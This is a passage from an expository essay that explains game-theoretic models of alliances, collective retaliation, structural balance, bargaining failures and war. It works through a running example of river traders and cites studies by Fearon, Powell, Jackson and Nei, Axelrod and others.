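Cato and Ben belong to no village that could punish either of them, but if they trade with each other every week, Ben can make that trade depend on Cato's help. With a discount factor of 0.8, future cooperation with Ben is worth 2 × 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 8 more to Cato than mutual defection. If Cato refuses to join a raid and also cheats Ben on this week's load, he gains 2 and avoids the loss from raiding, but gives up the 8. He will therefore help as long as the raid reduces his payoff by no more than 6. The raid in the opening example reduces it by 4, so he joins, though he wouldn't have done so for the sake of the river as a whole. With a discount factor of 0.5, future cooperation is worth only 2 more than mutual defection, which is just enough to stop him from cheating on deliveries but not enough to make him join a raid as well.

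Wolitzky traces the principle to Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston's 1990 study of firms that compete in several markets. If one relationship is worth more than is needed to prevent cheating in it, the surplus can support cooperation in another.

The weak point is that Ben may not carry out his threat, because once the raid is over he may be short of partners and unwilling to lose another. The other traders have even less reason to shun Cato for letting Ben down. Matthew Jackson, Tomas Rodriguez-Barraquer and Xu Tan raised this objection in 2012 in their model of neighbours who exchange favours. They accept that refusing a favour may end the friendship between the two people concerned, but see no reason to assume that everyone else will cut off the person who refused if they would all be better off keeping him.

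Cato also has to decide how firmly to commit to Ben. Snyder argued in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984) that an ally who reduces his risk of abandonment increases his risk of entrapment, and vice versa. If Cato gives Ben lukewarm support, Ben may look for a better ally or fail to help when Cato needs him. If Cato promises to come whatever happens, Ben risks less by provoking Ada.

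The choice also affects Ada. A firm stand reassures Ben but may convince her that both men are hostile, while conciliation calms her but makes Ben doubt his ally. Snyder illustrated the dilemma with the European powers between 1904 and 1914. He thought it was more severe among several major powers than between two, because a disappointed ally can find another partner when there are several.

Allies resolve the dilemma in different ways. Christensen and Snyder, in *Chain gangs and passed bucks* (1990), contrasted two outcomes. States in a chain gang are tied so closely to their allies that one member can drag the rest into war, as happened in 1914. States that pass the buck leave the fighting to someone else, as Britain, France and the Soviet Union did with Germany in the 1930s. They proposed that leaders tie themselves to their allies when they believe that attackers have the advantage, and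 pass the buck when they believe that defenders do. If one raid could put Ben out of business, Cato has to come at once or lose him, but if Ben can hold out for months, Cato can wait and let Ada wear herself down.

The raid can also earn Cato a reputation for helping among traders other than Ben. Dora may choose Cato as an ally because she saw him stand by Ben, but only if she knows why he attacked. Wolitzky stresses that the scope for cooperation depends on whether people know only what someone did or also know the circumstances. If Fay hears only that Cato burned a boat, she can't tell whether he is a loyal ally or a pirate, so the raid may lower his standing with her.

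### Anger on someone else's behalf

Cato may retaliate because he is angry that Ada hurt his friend, rather than because he has calculated that it will benefit him. *Vicarious Retribution* (Lickel, Miller and colleagues, 2006) sets out a framework for this kind of collective retaliation. It includes cases in which neither the attacker nor the target was involved in the original offence, as when Cato attacks Emil because Ada cheated Ben.

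People also blame Emil when they see the other side as a single unit. They may think that he encouraged Ada, or that he could have stopped her and didn't. The same reasoning makes group liability useful as a deterrent, but angry people can apply it whether or not Emil had any influence over her.

Acting on the anger seems to bring relief. In three studies of emotions that people feel as members of a group, Maitner and colleagues (2006) found that anger gave way to satisfaction when the group did what the anger prompted it to do, and grew stronger when the group failed to act. The payoff tables don't include this private benefit of retaliating or the added anger from holding back. Only the side that retaliates feels the relief, so Ben's friends may feel that the matter is settled just as Emil's friends begin to feel angry.

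### Helping one's own side and harming the other

A raid on Ada helps Ben and hurts Ada, so it doesn't reveal which of the two Cato wanted. In 2008 Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv designed a game that separates the motives. Two groups of three play, and each player receives ten tokens. A player can do three things with a token:

- keep it, and earn 2 units of money;
- put it in a pool that pays 1 unit to each member of her own group, herself included;
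- put it in a pool that does the same and also takes 1 unit from each member of the other group.

A player who gives 2 units to either pool loses 1 on balance and brings her group 3, so harming the other group costs her nothing extra. Players who contributed almost always chose the harmless pool. When group members could talk among themselves beforehand, they gave more to the harmless pool but no more to the harmful one.

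The researchers compared this with an older version of the game that offers only the harmful pool. Players contributed there too, although every token hurt the other side. So people who have no wish to harm outsiders may still do so when they have no other way to help their friends. This fits the low rate of destruction in *Pointless vendettas*, where hurting the other group helped nobody. It also suggests that whether Cato's loyalty to Ben harms Ada depends largely on what Ben asks for. Cato can lend Ben a boat without hurting anyone, but if Ben asks for a raid, the same loyalty leads Cato to attack Ada.

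These were small groups with no history of conflict, and neither had been attacked beforehand. Real allies usually join a fight after someone has been hurt, when anger may make the harmful pool more attractive.

Klaus Abbink, Jordi Brandts and colleagues (2010) studied groups that had no peaceful way to help their members. Two groups of four competed in a lottery contest, and every member of the winning group received the same prize. In theory, a group should spend no more in total than a single player would, because each member has less reason to spend when the others do. With a prize of 100 for each member, a group should spend 25 in total, or about 6 per member.

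Towards the end of the experiment, groups wasted 257 per cent of the predicted amount on the contest. In another version, group members could see one another's contributions and pay to reduce one another's earnings. Waste then rose to 869 per cent of the prediction, and contributions within a group became more alike.

In a public good game, punishing free riders usually makes everyone better off. In a contest between groups, however, the free rider is the person who declines to fight, and punishing her makes her put her share of the money into the battle. The other group does the same, so neither improves its chances and both lose more. Cato's reluctance to pay for Ben's war, the obstacle this section began with, also limits the fighting. A group removes that limit if it punishes members who stay at home. In Fearon and Laitin's policing equilibrium, the group instead punishes the member who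 attacked an outsider.

The two experiments are compatible because most of Halevy's players avoided harming outsiders when they could help their group in another way, an option Abbink's players didn't have. Abbink's result more closely matches an alliance already at war, where members can see who turned up to fight. Before the fighting starts, allies can still lend boats or compensate Ben for his losses, so Halevy's result gives more reason to expect the quarrel to stay small.

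## When does the threat of joint retaliation prevent war, and when does it widen it?

If Ada knows that the other traders will side with Ben, she has more to lose by cheating him. Every pair on the river exchanges goods each week, so she has five partnerships at stake. Cheating Ben gains her 2 this week, as before. If k partners respond by ending cooperation for good, she loses 2k in every later week, so she stays honest when

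2 ≤ 2k × δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/(1 + k).

The threshold for Ada's discount factor is 1/2 if only Ben would punish her and 1/6 if all five partners would. (The fully informed community in the previous section still needed 1/2, because each trader there met only one partner a week.) If Ada's discount factor is 0.3, she will cheat Ben when only he would punish her, but three partners acting together are enough to deter her. Each partner who joins in also gives up 2 a week, so she may expect some of them to stay out, and only those she expects to join count towards k.

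The formula assumes that Ada can cheat only one partner at a time. But if cheating Ben will lose her all five partners, she has no reason to cheat only him. Cheating all five in the same week gains her 10 and loses her 10 in every later week, which takes the threshold back to 1/2. In general, if she can cheat j of her k partners before the others find out, she needs a discount factor of at least j/(j + k) to keep cooperating. A joint threat therefore adds deterrence only if some partners are warned before she can cheat them. If Ada's loads leave on different days, Ben can warn the others on Monday evening and they can withhold their own goods on Tuesday. If all the loads leave at dawn on Monday, she can cheat all five before anyone is warned, and the joint threat gives her a reason to do so if she cheats at all.

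Joint retaliation still helps when some partnerships are more tempting to betray than others. Suppose Ada would get 9 from cheating Ben, but only 5 from cheating any of her other four partners. Ben's threat alone would deter her only if her discount factor were at least 3/4. If all five partners retaliate together, cheating everyone gains her 6 + 8 = 14 once but loses her 10 a week afterwards, so a discount factor of about 0.58 is enough. This is Bernheim and Whinston's principle from the previous section, applied to several partners at once.

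Mistakes do more damage under joint punishment, however. Suppose one in a hundred of Ada's loads goes astray and her partners never forgive. If each partner punishes only his or her own losses, each partnership lasts a hundred weeks on average. If they punish together, the first lost load ends all five partnerships, after about twenty weeks on average. In-group policing avoids this when a group is willing to do it.

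The same trade-off is harsher when the threat is a raid. A fight between Ada and Ben involves two traders, or six if all their allies join. If each trader suffers equally in either kind of fight, joint retaliation reduces total harm only if it prevents more than two-thirds of fights.

### Why alliances alone do not keep the peace

Allies who can defend Ben together can also attack someone else, or turn on Ben. Jackson and Nei model this problem in *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* (2014). Countries form alliances in pairs, and each alliance costs a little to maintain. A country can attack with any of its allies, and the victim can call on any of its own allies who have not joined the attackers. The attackers win if their combined strength is more than γ times that of the defenders, so defence has the advantage when γ is above 1.

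A network of alliances is *war-stable* if it meets three conditions. No country is open to a successful attack. No two countries could make a successful attack possible by forming a new alliance. And either partner in any existing alliance would become open to a successful attack by dropping it.

Three traders are enough to show the problem. Let Ben, Cato and Dora be equally strong, with γ = 1.5, so that two can defeat one but one cannot defeat another. The possible networks all fail:

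- With no alliances, Ben and Cato can form one and defeat Dora.
- With one alliance, the two partners can attack the third trader at once.
- If Ben has alliances with both Cato and Dora, he and Cato can attack Dora, whose only ally is now one of her attackers.
- If all three have alliances with one another, any two can attack the third.

Raising γ to 2 makes everyone safe without allies, so the traders drop their alliances to save the expense. Jackson and Nei prove that with three or more countries and any distribution of strength, only a network with no alliances can be war-stable, and only if every country can hold off any two others by itself. Since the proof covers any military technology, nuclear weapons held by a few countries cannot explain a stable network of alliances in this model.

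The result depends partly on who can attack together. In a version where all the attackers must be allied with one another, large groups of equally strong countries can form war-stable networks if attack has the advantage, because everyone then needs their allies. The model also has no repeated play, so Cato loses no reputation by turning on Dora, and nobody refuses to deal with him later. The theorem shows that military calculation alone doesn't hold alliances together, but the punishments that earlier sections described might.

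Jackson and Nei's own remedy is trade. In their model, allies can trade as well as give each other military help, so countries keep partners they don't need for defence, and this protects them.

The first is that each country has more defenders than it needs. Suppose ten trading partners is the most profitable number and no two countries share more than two partners. The network is then stable if γ is at least 11/7, or about 1.57, however rich the spoils of war are. The limit on shared partners matters because a country's partners could otherwise combine against it.

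Second, conquering a trading partner destroys the trade. Seizing Ada's boats and landing places may be worth 10, but defeating her takes at least two attackers, so each gets no more than 5. If future trade with her is worth 6 to each of them, they leave her alone. Even closely knit groups can then be stable, and if each member has ten partners, γ need only be about 1.22.

The history of the past two centuries looks something like the model. From 1816 to 1950 the average country had 2.5 alliances, and an alliance had about a 70 per cent chance of still existing five years later. After 1950 the average country had 10.5, and the chance of survival rose to 95 per cent. Exports grew from about 7 per cent of world output in 1950 to 25 per cent in 2012. Wars became much rarer, though the size of the fall depends on the measure:

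| Average per year | 1820–1959 | 1960–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Wars per 10,000 pairs of countries | 5.6 | 0.5 |
| Wars per 100 countries | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Military disputes, including wars, per 1,000 pairs | 6 | 3 |

The fall per pair is the most striking but also the most sensitive to the number of countries, which rose from 23 in 1816 to 192 in 2003. Each new country adds a possible war with every existing one, including many it could hardly reach. The threefold fall per country is probably a better measure.

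It is harder to say whether trade caused the fall. Exports made up 11.9 per cent of world output in 1913, the year before the First World War began, and slightly less in 1973. Jackson and Nei attribute part of the calm before 1914 to the military superiority of Germany and Austria-Hungary over France and Russia, which faded as France and Russia recovered. For 1950 to 2000, they find that neighbouring countries that traded more with each other fought fewer wars, and that a country's odds of being at war were about 8 per cent lower for each additional trading partner. The second estimate was statistically weak and lost significance once they allowed for lasting differences between countries. They warn that income, technology and democracy changed over the same period.

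Trade with others can also weaken the bond between two countries. Jackson and Nei cite work by Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig, which found that two countries were less likely to have a military dispute when they traded more with each other, but more likely when one of them traded more with everyone else. If Ada has plenty of other customers, losing Ben hurts her less.

### How a quarrel divides a group into two camps

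The countries in Jackson and Nei's model choose allies by calculating what they stand to gain. People with two quarrelling friends may take sides simply because staying friends with both is awkward. *Structural balance*, a theory that grew out of psychologist Fritz Heider's 1946 work, deals with this pressure. In this theory, every relation is either friendly or hostile, and a triangle of relations is balanced if a friend's friend is a friend and an enemy's enemy is a friend. If friendship is +1 and hostility is −1, a triangle is balanced when the three numbers multiply to +1.

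Emil is friendly with Ada and with Ben, who are feuding with each other, so their triangle multiplies to −1. He can reconcile them or drop one of them. In *Analysis of a Continuous-time Model of Structural Balance*, by Marvel, Kleinberg and colleagues (2010), the strength of each relation decides which. In the three-person version, each relation changes at a rate equal to the product of the other two:

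| Relation | Starting strength | Initial rate of change |
|---|---|---|
| Ada and Emil | 3 | 1 × (−2) = −2 |
| Ada and Ben | −2 | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| Emil and Ben | 1 | 3 × (−2) = −6 |

While the triangle is unbalanced, the squares of the three strengths all fall at the same rate, so the weakest relation, here Emil's friendship with Ben, reaches zero first. By then Ada and Emil's friendship has weakened to about 2.8 and Ada and Ben's hostility to about −1.7. The product of these two is negative, which pushes Emil into hostility with Ben, on Ada's side. The triangle is now balanced, and all three relations grow stronger. If both of Emil's friendships had been stronger than the feud, for example 3 and 2 against −1, the feud would have reached zero first and turned into a friendship instead.

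With more people, balancing one triangle can unbalance others. Six traders form twenty triangles. If Ada and Ben quarrel while everyone else stays friends, four triangles become unbalanced, one for each of the other traders. If Emil then breaks with Ben, his triangle with Ada and Ben becomes balanced. But Cato, Dora and Fay are each still friends with both Ben and Emil, so three more triangles become unbalanced and the total rises from four to six.

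In *Dynamics of Social Balance on Networks*, Antal, Krapivsky and Redner followed such chains of repairs under two rules. Under the first, people fix one triangle at a time without considering the rest. If a triangle has one hostile relation, they mend it with probability p and otherwise break one of the friendships. If all three relations are hostile, two of the people make friends. When p was below 1/2, the simulated groups ended in two hostile camps, but the time this takes grows faster than exponentially with the size of the group, so a large society might go on changing sides almost indefinitely. When p was 1/2 or more, large groups almost always ended up all friends.

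Under the second rule, people change a relation only if the total number of unbalanced triangles does not rise. Emil may not break with Ben, because that would raise the total from four to six. The only change the rule allows is for Ada and Ben to make peace, which removes all four. *Social Balance on Networks*, by the same researchers, reports that groups split into two camps of nearly equal size if fewer than about 40 per cent of their relations were friendly at the start, and ended in general friendship if more than about two-thirds were. Between those figures, they split into two camps of unequal size.

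Marvel and colleagues reached a similar result for relations of varying strength. In their full model, the relation between players i and j changes according to

dxᵢⱼ/dt = Σₖ xᵢₖxₖⱼ,

so every third party k pushes i and j together if the two feel the same way about k, and apart if they don't. Mathematically, the whole table of relations is a sum of separate patterns. The pattern with the largest positive weight, called the leading eigenvector, grows fastest and eventually swamps the others. It gives each player a positive or negative number, and players whose numbers share a sign end up in the same camp. For large groups with random starting relations, the researchers proved that this almost certainly leads to one friendly bloc or two hostile ones. If average friendliness starts above zero, nearly everyone joins one bloc. If it starts at zero, the group splits about evenly.

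When tested on estimates of how much 17 countries were inclined to side with one another in 1939, the model put all of them except Denmark and Portugal on the correct side in the Second World War. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single war already known to have had two sides. The researchers call the model a "mathematical cartoon" of one social pressure.

Under that pressure, no player can stay neutral. Fay, who stayed out of the war on the river, would have to become someone's friend and someone else's enemy. The models also leave out players' strength, their losses and their decisions about whether to fight. *Structural balance in complex networks*, a review by Vaccario, Górski and colleagues (2026), finds the evidence strongest for small triangles and weakest for whole systems. It also notes that a balanced network can be thoroughly polarized.

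The two theories even disagree about whether the danger is between camps or within them once two camps have formed. Take two blocs of three equally strong traders, with γ = 1.5. If one bloc attacks a member of the other, its strength of 3 falls short of the 4.5 it needs. But two members of the same bloc can defeat the third, because their strength of 2 exceeds 1.5. Structural balance assumes that friends don't attack each other, whereas Jackson and Nei assume that they will if they gain from it.

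The historical record fits neither picture neatly. Jackson and Nei examined 95 wars between 1823 and 2003 in which at least one side had three or more countries. None of these wars was between two groups of three or more countries in which every country was allied with all the others on its side. Attacking countries had 61 per cent of the possible alliances with one another, and defending countries had 33 per cent. Countries can be friends without a treaty, so these figures are stronger evidence against fully allied blocs than against the idea that countries take sides.

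### Do defence pacts deter attacks?

A defence pact can deter an attacker only if the attacker believes that the ally will join the war. Leeds (2003), in *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?*, argued that treaties matter because potential attackers learn from them who would intervene, and that what they learn depends on the treaty. She found that disputes were less likely when a potential target had allies who had promised to defend it. By the same logic, an offensive pact may embolden an attacker, since theory predicts that its allies will join the war on its side, as Johnson notes in *Alliance treaty obligations and war intervention*.

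Other researchers have reached different conclusions from similar data. In *Alliances and War* (Williams, 2026), a simple test on pairs of countries from 1816 to 2014 found no significant evidence that defence pacts protected their members from military confrontations or made them more likely to start one. Williams suspects that the test was too blunt, because it counted every defence pact, including those that could not have applied to the dispute in question. He contrasts it with a 2011 study by Jesse Johnson and Brett Ashley Leeds, who found strong evidence of deterrence after leaving out secret pacts, pacts aimed at some other country and pacts that did not oblige members to help the target. Seung-Whan Choi analysed alliances in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries in a 2025 study and concluded that on the whole they tend to deter war.

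The disagreement may partly reflect differences between cases. *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?* re-analyses the data from both sides and finds suggestive evidence that alliances provoke conflict only between opponents with no recent history of conflict or alliances, and deter it where such a history exists. That makes sense if an old enemy learns little from a new pact about its rival's intentions that it did not already suspect, while an opponent with no such history sees the pact as preparation for an attack.

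Comparing countries with and without pacts can also mislead, because countries seek allies when they feel threatened. Suppose a threatened country has a 20 per cent chance of being attacked over ten years, a pact halves that to 10 per cent, and an unthreatened country has a 2 per cent chance. If all the threatened countries sign pacts and no others do, countries with allies will be attacked five times as often as countries without them, even though each pact halved the risk. To correct for this, researchers would need to know how likely each country was to be attacked without its pact, which better data on treaty terms would not show.

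### What broken promises reveal

The first section said that allies kept about 75 per cent of their promises. That figure comes from Brett Ashley Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara McLaughlin Mitchell, who studied wars up to 1944. In 2018 Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann extended the period to 2003 and found that allies kept their promises about half the time. The rate was roughly two-thirds before 1945 and little more than a fifth afterwards.

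Neither study can show how reliable alliances are in general, because wars test only the alliances that failed to deter an attack. In a hypothetical set of 100 defence pacts, 80 are firm, meaning the ally would help nine times in ten, and 20 are weak, meaning it would help three times in ten. The average is 78 per cent. Attackers can partly tell the pacts apart, so they attack four countries with firm pacts and ten with weak ones. On average, allies help in 3.6 of the four wars and 3 of the ten, or 47 per cent of all 14. The wartime record makes alliances look much less reliable than they are because attackers tended to avoid the reliable ones.

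This could account for some of the low rate after 1945, if the firmest pacts of the period discouraged attack and so were never tested. But allies may also have become less willing to fight, and the war records alone can't separate the two explanations. Not every untested promise was a successful deterrent, because some alliance members would have been safe without an alliance.

The joint threat failed in different ways in Christensen and Snyder's two cases. In the 1930s the other powers passed the buck, so k in the formula above was small and Germany had little to fear from them together. In 1914 k was large, but the threat still did not prevent the war, and the allies widened it by keeping their promises. Even then the blocs were less solid than balance theory would suggest, since Italy belonged to the Triple Alliance with Germany and Austria-Hungary but stayed neutral in 1914 and joined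 the other side in 1915.

Secrecy may have made matters worse before 1914. Raymond Kuo suggested in 2019 that almost all alliances between 1870 and 1916 may have been covert or implied. A secret promise can bring Cato into Ben's war, but it can't deter Ada from starting that war, because she doesn't know about the promise.

Public promises do not always drag allies into war. In *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, Beckley studied several decades of American conflicts and found that alliances drew the United States into far fewer of them than many observers assume. A powerful country can refuse a weaker ally more easily than the ally can refuse it, so the finding may not hold for smaller states. Peh, Park and Paik (2026) note that alliances can also reduce conflict by letting states restrain their partners. For example, Cato can promise to defend Ben if Ada attacks and to stay at home if Ben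 burns the first boat. If both believe him, Ada has less reason to attack and Ben has less reason to provoke her.

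## How do such wars end with one coalition dominant?

Suppose Ben, Cato and Dora have a 60 per cent chance of beating Ada and Emil in a fight over landing places worth 100, and a war would destroy 20 of that value. Ben's side can expect 0.6 × 80 = 48 from fighting, and Ada's side 0.4 × 80 = 32. Any peaceful division that gives Ben's side between 48 and 68 is therefore better for both sides than war.

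Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that the central puzzle about war is why two sides fail to reach a bargain that both would prefer to fighting. A theory has to explain this failure, and it isn't enough to point out that no authority stops them from fighting or that each might gain more than it loses. Political scientists call this approach the *bargaining model of war*.

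### Why the sides do not settle

One of Fearon's answers is private information. Suppose Ada doesn't know whether Ben's side is strong, with an 80 per cent chance of winning, or weak, with a 40 per cent chance. A strong side will refuse anything less than 64, and a weak side will refuse anything less than 32. Ada can offer 64 and keep 36 for certain. If she offers 32, she keeps 68 when Ben's side is weak, but when it is strong they fight a war that is worth only 16 to her. The low offer is better for her on average as long as she thinks the chance that his side is strong is below about 62 per cent. If she makes that offer and his side is strong, war breaks out. Ben can't prevent it by telling her that his side is strong, because he would tell her the same if it were weak.

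Private information explains how a war begins better than why it continues. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, pointed out that after a few years of fighting, each side usually has a good idea of the other's strength and resolve. He also argued that private information gives an odd account of 1939. Britain went to war because it was unwilling to concede what Hitler wanted, not because it had underestimated how much that was, and it became more willing to fight as it learned more about his aims.

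Powell put more weight on Fearon's other main answer, the *commitment problem*, in which a bargain exists but one side would later have a reason to break it. Suppose the landing places yield 100 this year and 100 next year, and a war now would destroy a fifth of each year's yield. Ben's side has an 80 per cent chance of winning today, but Ada is building boats, so his side's chance will fall to 30 per cent by next year.

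- If Ben's side fights now, it can expect 0.8 × (80 + 80) = 128.
- If it waits, Ada can give it at most the whole 100 this year. Next year she will have no reason to give it more than it could then get by fighting, which is 0.3 × 80 = 24. The total is 124.

So Ben's side attacks. Ada would promise it 30 next year to prevent the attack, since she can expect only 32 from a war and would get 70 from the deal, but nobody can hold her to the promise. If the chance of Ben's side winning were going to fall only to 50 per cent, waiting would be worth up to 140 to it and the two sides could settle. With these figures, war is unavoidable if that chance will fall below 35 per cent, which is why Powell stressed that the shift in power has to be large and rapid.

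Powell found the same mechanism in disputes over things that affect future strength. If Ada gives up a landing place that controls the river, she will be weaker when Ben makes his next demand. He also reinterpreted Fearon's third and least favoured explanation, that some prizes cannot be divided. Two sides could draw lots for such a prize instead of fighting, but the loser might not honour the result.

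Monteiro and Debs (2018) observed in *An Economic Theory of War* that large, rapid shifts in economic power are very rare. Economic growth alone may therefore explain few wars. But an alliance can change the balance of power suddenly. If Cato is due to join Ben next month, Ada has the same reason to attack now as a declining state has to attack a rising one.

In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) raised the more basic objection that the theory does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. A battle does not make Ada's promises more reliable. But destroying her fleet solves the problem because Ben's side then no longer needs her promises, which gives it a reason to fight on until it dominates.

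### Why small advantages grow

When everyone in a battle can attack everyone else, a small lead in numbers can grow quickly. Frederick Lanchester described this in 1916 with what is now called the *square law*. Let x and y be the number of boats on each side, and suppose that every boat disables enemy boats at the same rate a. Then

dx/dt = −ay and dy/dt = −ax.

Both x² and y² fall at the rate 2axy, so the difference between them stays the same. If five boats fight four equally good ones until the four are gone, the larger side has √(25 − 16) = 3 boats left. Its lead grows during the battle, from 5 to 4 at the start to about 3.6 to 2 when the smaller side is down to 2 boats.

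If the same four boats arrive one pair at a time, they do much less damage. The five have √(25 − 4) ≈ 4.6 boats left after fighting the first pair and √(21 − 4) ≈ 4.1 after the second. The larger side can also lose its advantage by splitting up. If the five arrive as a group of three and then a group of two, the four beat both groups and have about 1.7 boats left.

Allies who mean to help should therefore join at the start. Suppose each of the six traders has 10 boats, so that Ben, Cato and Dora have 30 against Ada and Emil's 20. If Fay stays out, the three win with about 22 boats left. If she joins only after Ada and Emil have lost, she loses all 10 of her boats and the winners still have 20. If she joins Ada and Emil at the start, the sides are equal, with 30 boats each.

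Whether the square law applies depends on how the sides fight. If a river is so narrow that boats can only meet one against one, both sides lose boats at the same rate. A side with five boats that fights a side with four is left with one, whether the four arrive together or separately.

The contest formula from the first section can cover both kinds of fighting if we raise each side's effort to a power γ before working out the shares. Suppose two sides stake 5 and 4, and the winner takes the loser's stake. When γ is 1, the richer side wins five times in nine, but it risks more than it can gain, so on average it breaks even. When γ is 2, as under the square law, it gains about 0.5 on average, and when γ is 1/2 it loses about 0.25. In *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation*, De Miguel-Arribas, Sun and colleagues (2025) call contests with γ above 1 "rich-rewarding" and those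 with γ below 1 "poor-rewarding". In this kind of contest, small advantages tend to grow only when γ is above 1.

### Tribute and the growth of blocs

A strong player may not have to fight at all if others will pay to be left alone. Axelrod (1995), in *A Model for the Emergence of New Political Actors*, simulated a world of such extortion. Ten actors sit in a circle, each starting with between 300 and 500 units of wealth. Each simulated year goes as follows:

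1. The program picks three actors at random, one after another. Each may demand tribute from a neighbour. It looks for a target that is weak compared with itself but rich enough to be worth robbing, and makes no demand if every possible target is stronger.
2. The target either pays 250, or all it has if that is less, or fights. It fights only if that would cost it less than paying.
3. If there is a fight, each side loses a quarter of the other side's wealth.
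4. At the end of the year, every actor receives 20.

Suppose an actor with 400 fights one with 300. The richer one loses 75 and the poorer one loses 100, leaving them with 325 and 200, so the gap between them grows. A target with at least 250 will fight any attacker with less than 1,000, because it would lose a quarter of the attacker's wealth by fighting, which is less than the tribute of 250. Since nobody starts with more than 500, early demands usually lead to war.

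Alliances grow out of *commitments*, which run from 0 to 100 per cent and start at zero. The commitment between two actors rises by 10 points whenever one pays tribute to the other or they fight on the same side, and falls by 10 whenever they fight on opposite sides. When a war breaks out, an adjacent actor joins the side to which it is more committed and contributes that percentage of its wealth. If it is equally committed to both, it stays out. An actor can reach a more distant target only if everyone in between joins it.

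In Axelrod's first run, actor 5 turned one victim into an ally and used that ally's support to gain a second. Actor 5 made its first demand in year 9, on actor 4, which fought and fared worse. The next year actor 4 paid. In year 11, actor 4's support allowed actor 5 to reach actor 3, which also paid. When actor 2 refused a demand in year 14, actors 3 and 4 fought on actor 5's side.

Fighting then sorts the actors into blocs, much as structural balance theory predicts. In the second run, the only commitments in year 25 were weak ones between near neighbours. By year 50, the ten actors had split into two blocs with no commitments between them.

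The runs did not usually end with a single winner. The first three produced three, four and two wealthy actors. The second run had no fights after year 200, while wars around year 900 in the first destroyed more than three-quarters of all wealth. In runs of up to 10,000 years, large wars kept recurring, and strong actors rose and fell. Starting rich did not help. Half of the 14 actors who ended the five runs with wealth above 10,000 had begun with less than average, partly because early wealth attracts demands.

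One actor tended to dominate when Axelrod let every actor reach all the others, as sea powers can. The river traders resemble the actors in this version of his model, since they all deal with one another.

In the five main runs, no member of a bloc fought its strongest member. Weaker members did fight one another, usually when the strongest was equally committed to both and stayed out of the fight. The strongest kept collecting tribute within its bloc. Because it targeted the richest members, it took from each in turn and kept them all weak, though occasionally one escaped demands long enough to become powerful itself.

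The greater danger to the strongest actor was its commitment to weak allies. In year 911 of the first run, actor 10 attacked actor 9. Actor 5, by then the strongest, was slightly committed to actor 9, so it joined the war on that side with 10 per cent of its wealth. Fighting together increased its commitment, so it contributed 20 per cent the next time. Five more wars with the same sides followed between 915 and 918, and actor 5's wealth collapsed. Axelrod compared this to "imperial overstretch", the historian Paul Kennedy's term for great powers that take on too many commitments.

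The absence of rebellions in Axelrod's model is weaker evidence than it looks. Axelrod noted that the rules allow several members to attack the strongest together. But each payment makes the victim more loyal to the extortionist, whereas a real victim may look for allies against him. Members of the model also can't be eliminated and don't consider what will happen after the next fight.

### When one alliance includes everyone

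*Dynamics of alliance formation and the egalitarian revolution* (Gavrilets, Duenez-Guzman and Vose, 2008) presents a related model, intended to represent apes and early humans, in which one alliance can absorb the whole group. When two members start a fight, each of the others notices it with some probability and may help one side. Members are more likely to help someone they like. A coalition's strength is its members' average fighting ability multiplied by the square of their number, following Lanchester, and its chance of winning is its share of the two sides' combined strength. Afterwards, those who won together like each other more and opponents like each other less. These feelings fade with time.

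As the group in this model gets larger, or its members notice more fights or remember them longer, it goes abruptly from no alliances to at least one whose members always support each other. Members of the same alliance then do about equally well, however good they are at fighting.

Adding births and deaths to the model can produce a single alliance. In one version, newcomers inherit their parents' friends and enemies. Members of larger alliances win more often and have more children, who join the same alliance, so one alliance grows until it includes everyone. Without this inheritance, several alliances usually persist.

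In some runs, the universal alliance broke up soon after it formed, because its members began fighting one another, and it formed again later. The alliance stayed fairly stable as long as at least one outsider was left, since victories over outsiders make the friendships among its members stronger and more equal.

The researchers conjectured that a universal alliance is stable when

2αNω²/μ > 10(V/m² + 1 − ω²),

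where N is the size of the group, α the rate at which each member gets into fights, ω the chance of noticing someone else's fight, and μ the rate at which feelings fade. The letters m and V stand for the average and variance of the four changes in feeling after a fight: between winners, between losers, of winners towards losers, and of losers towards winners. With 20 members and the paper's standard settings, the left side is 200 and the right side 277.5, so the alliance should break up, as it did. Halving the rate at which feelings fade raises the left side to 400, and in that simulation the alliance lasted. By the same formula, a group of 28 should hold together even at the standard rate.

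This ending differs from the one on the river, where three traders collect tolls from the rest. An alliance that includes everyone has no outsiders to take from, and in this model its members share what they win. Members also join fights without considering who is likely to win or what they would gain. The researchers accept that people today do consider these things, and warn against applying the model to them directly.

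### What favours balance

In most of these models, bystanders tend to join the stronger side, which makes it stronger still. A bystander who looks ahead might instead join the weaker side to stop the stronger one from becoming dominant.

Suppose Fay has 10 boats and can join either Ben, who has 30, or Ada, who has 20. Winners share the spoils in proportion to their boats, so Fay would get a quarter of the spoils if she won with Ben and a third if she won with Ada.

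| Power γ in the contest | Fay's expected share with Ben | Fay's expected share with Ada |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 15% | 17% |
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 20% | 17% |

If γ is 1, her better chance of winning with Ben exactly offsets her smaller share of the spoils. Under the square law, where numbers count most, she does better with Ben, so the spoils alone give her no reason to help Ada, the weaker side. She will help Ada only if she fears what Ben will do to her once Ada is gone.

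Fay and Ada can also help each other without fighting side by side. Several recent papers study two players who face the same opponent over separate prizes, and ask when one of them gains by giving resources to the other. In the *General Lotto* game, each player divides a budget among several contests, and whoever puts more into a contest wins it. Players may choose their amounts at random, as long as they stay within budget on average. If a player has X units for prizes worth φ and the opponent sends x units against her, she can expect

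φX/(2x) if X ≤ x, and φ(1 − x/(2X)) if X > x.

*Forming Alliances in the Fog of War* (Hakobyan, Shah and Marden, 2026) gives an example that I have scaled up and expressed in boats. Fay has 4 boats and contests landing places worth 12, Ada has 12 boats and contests places worth 10, and Ben's coalition has 10 boats to divide between the two contests.

| | Ben's boats sent against Fay | Ben's boats sent against Ada | Fay's payoff | Ada's payoff |
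|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gift | 7.6 | 2.4 | 3.16 | 9.00 |
| Ada gives Fay 2 boats | 8.5 | 1.5 | 4.24 | 9.24 |

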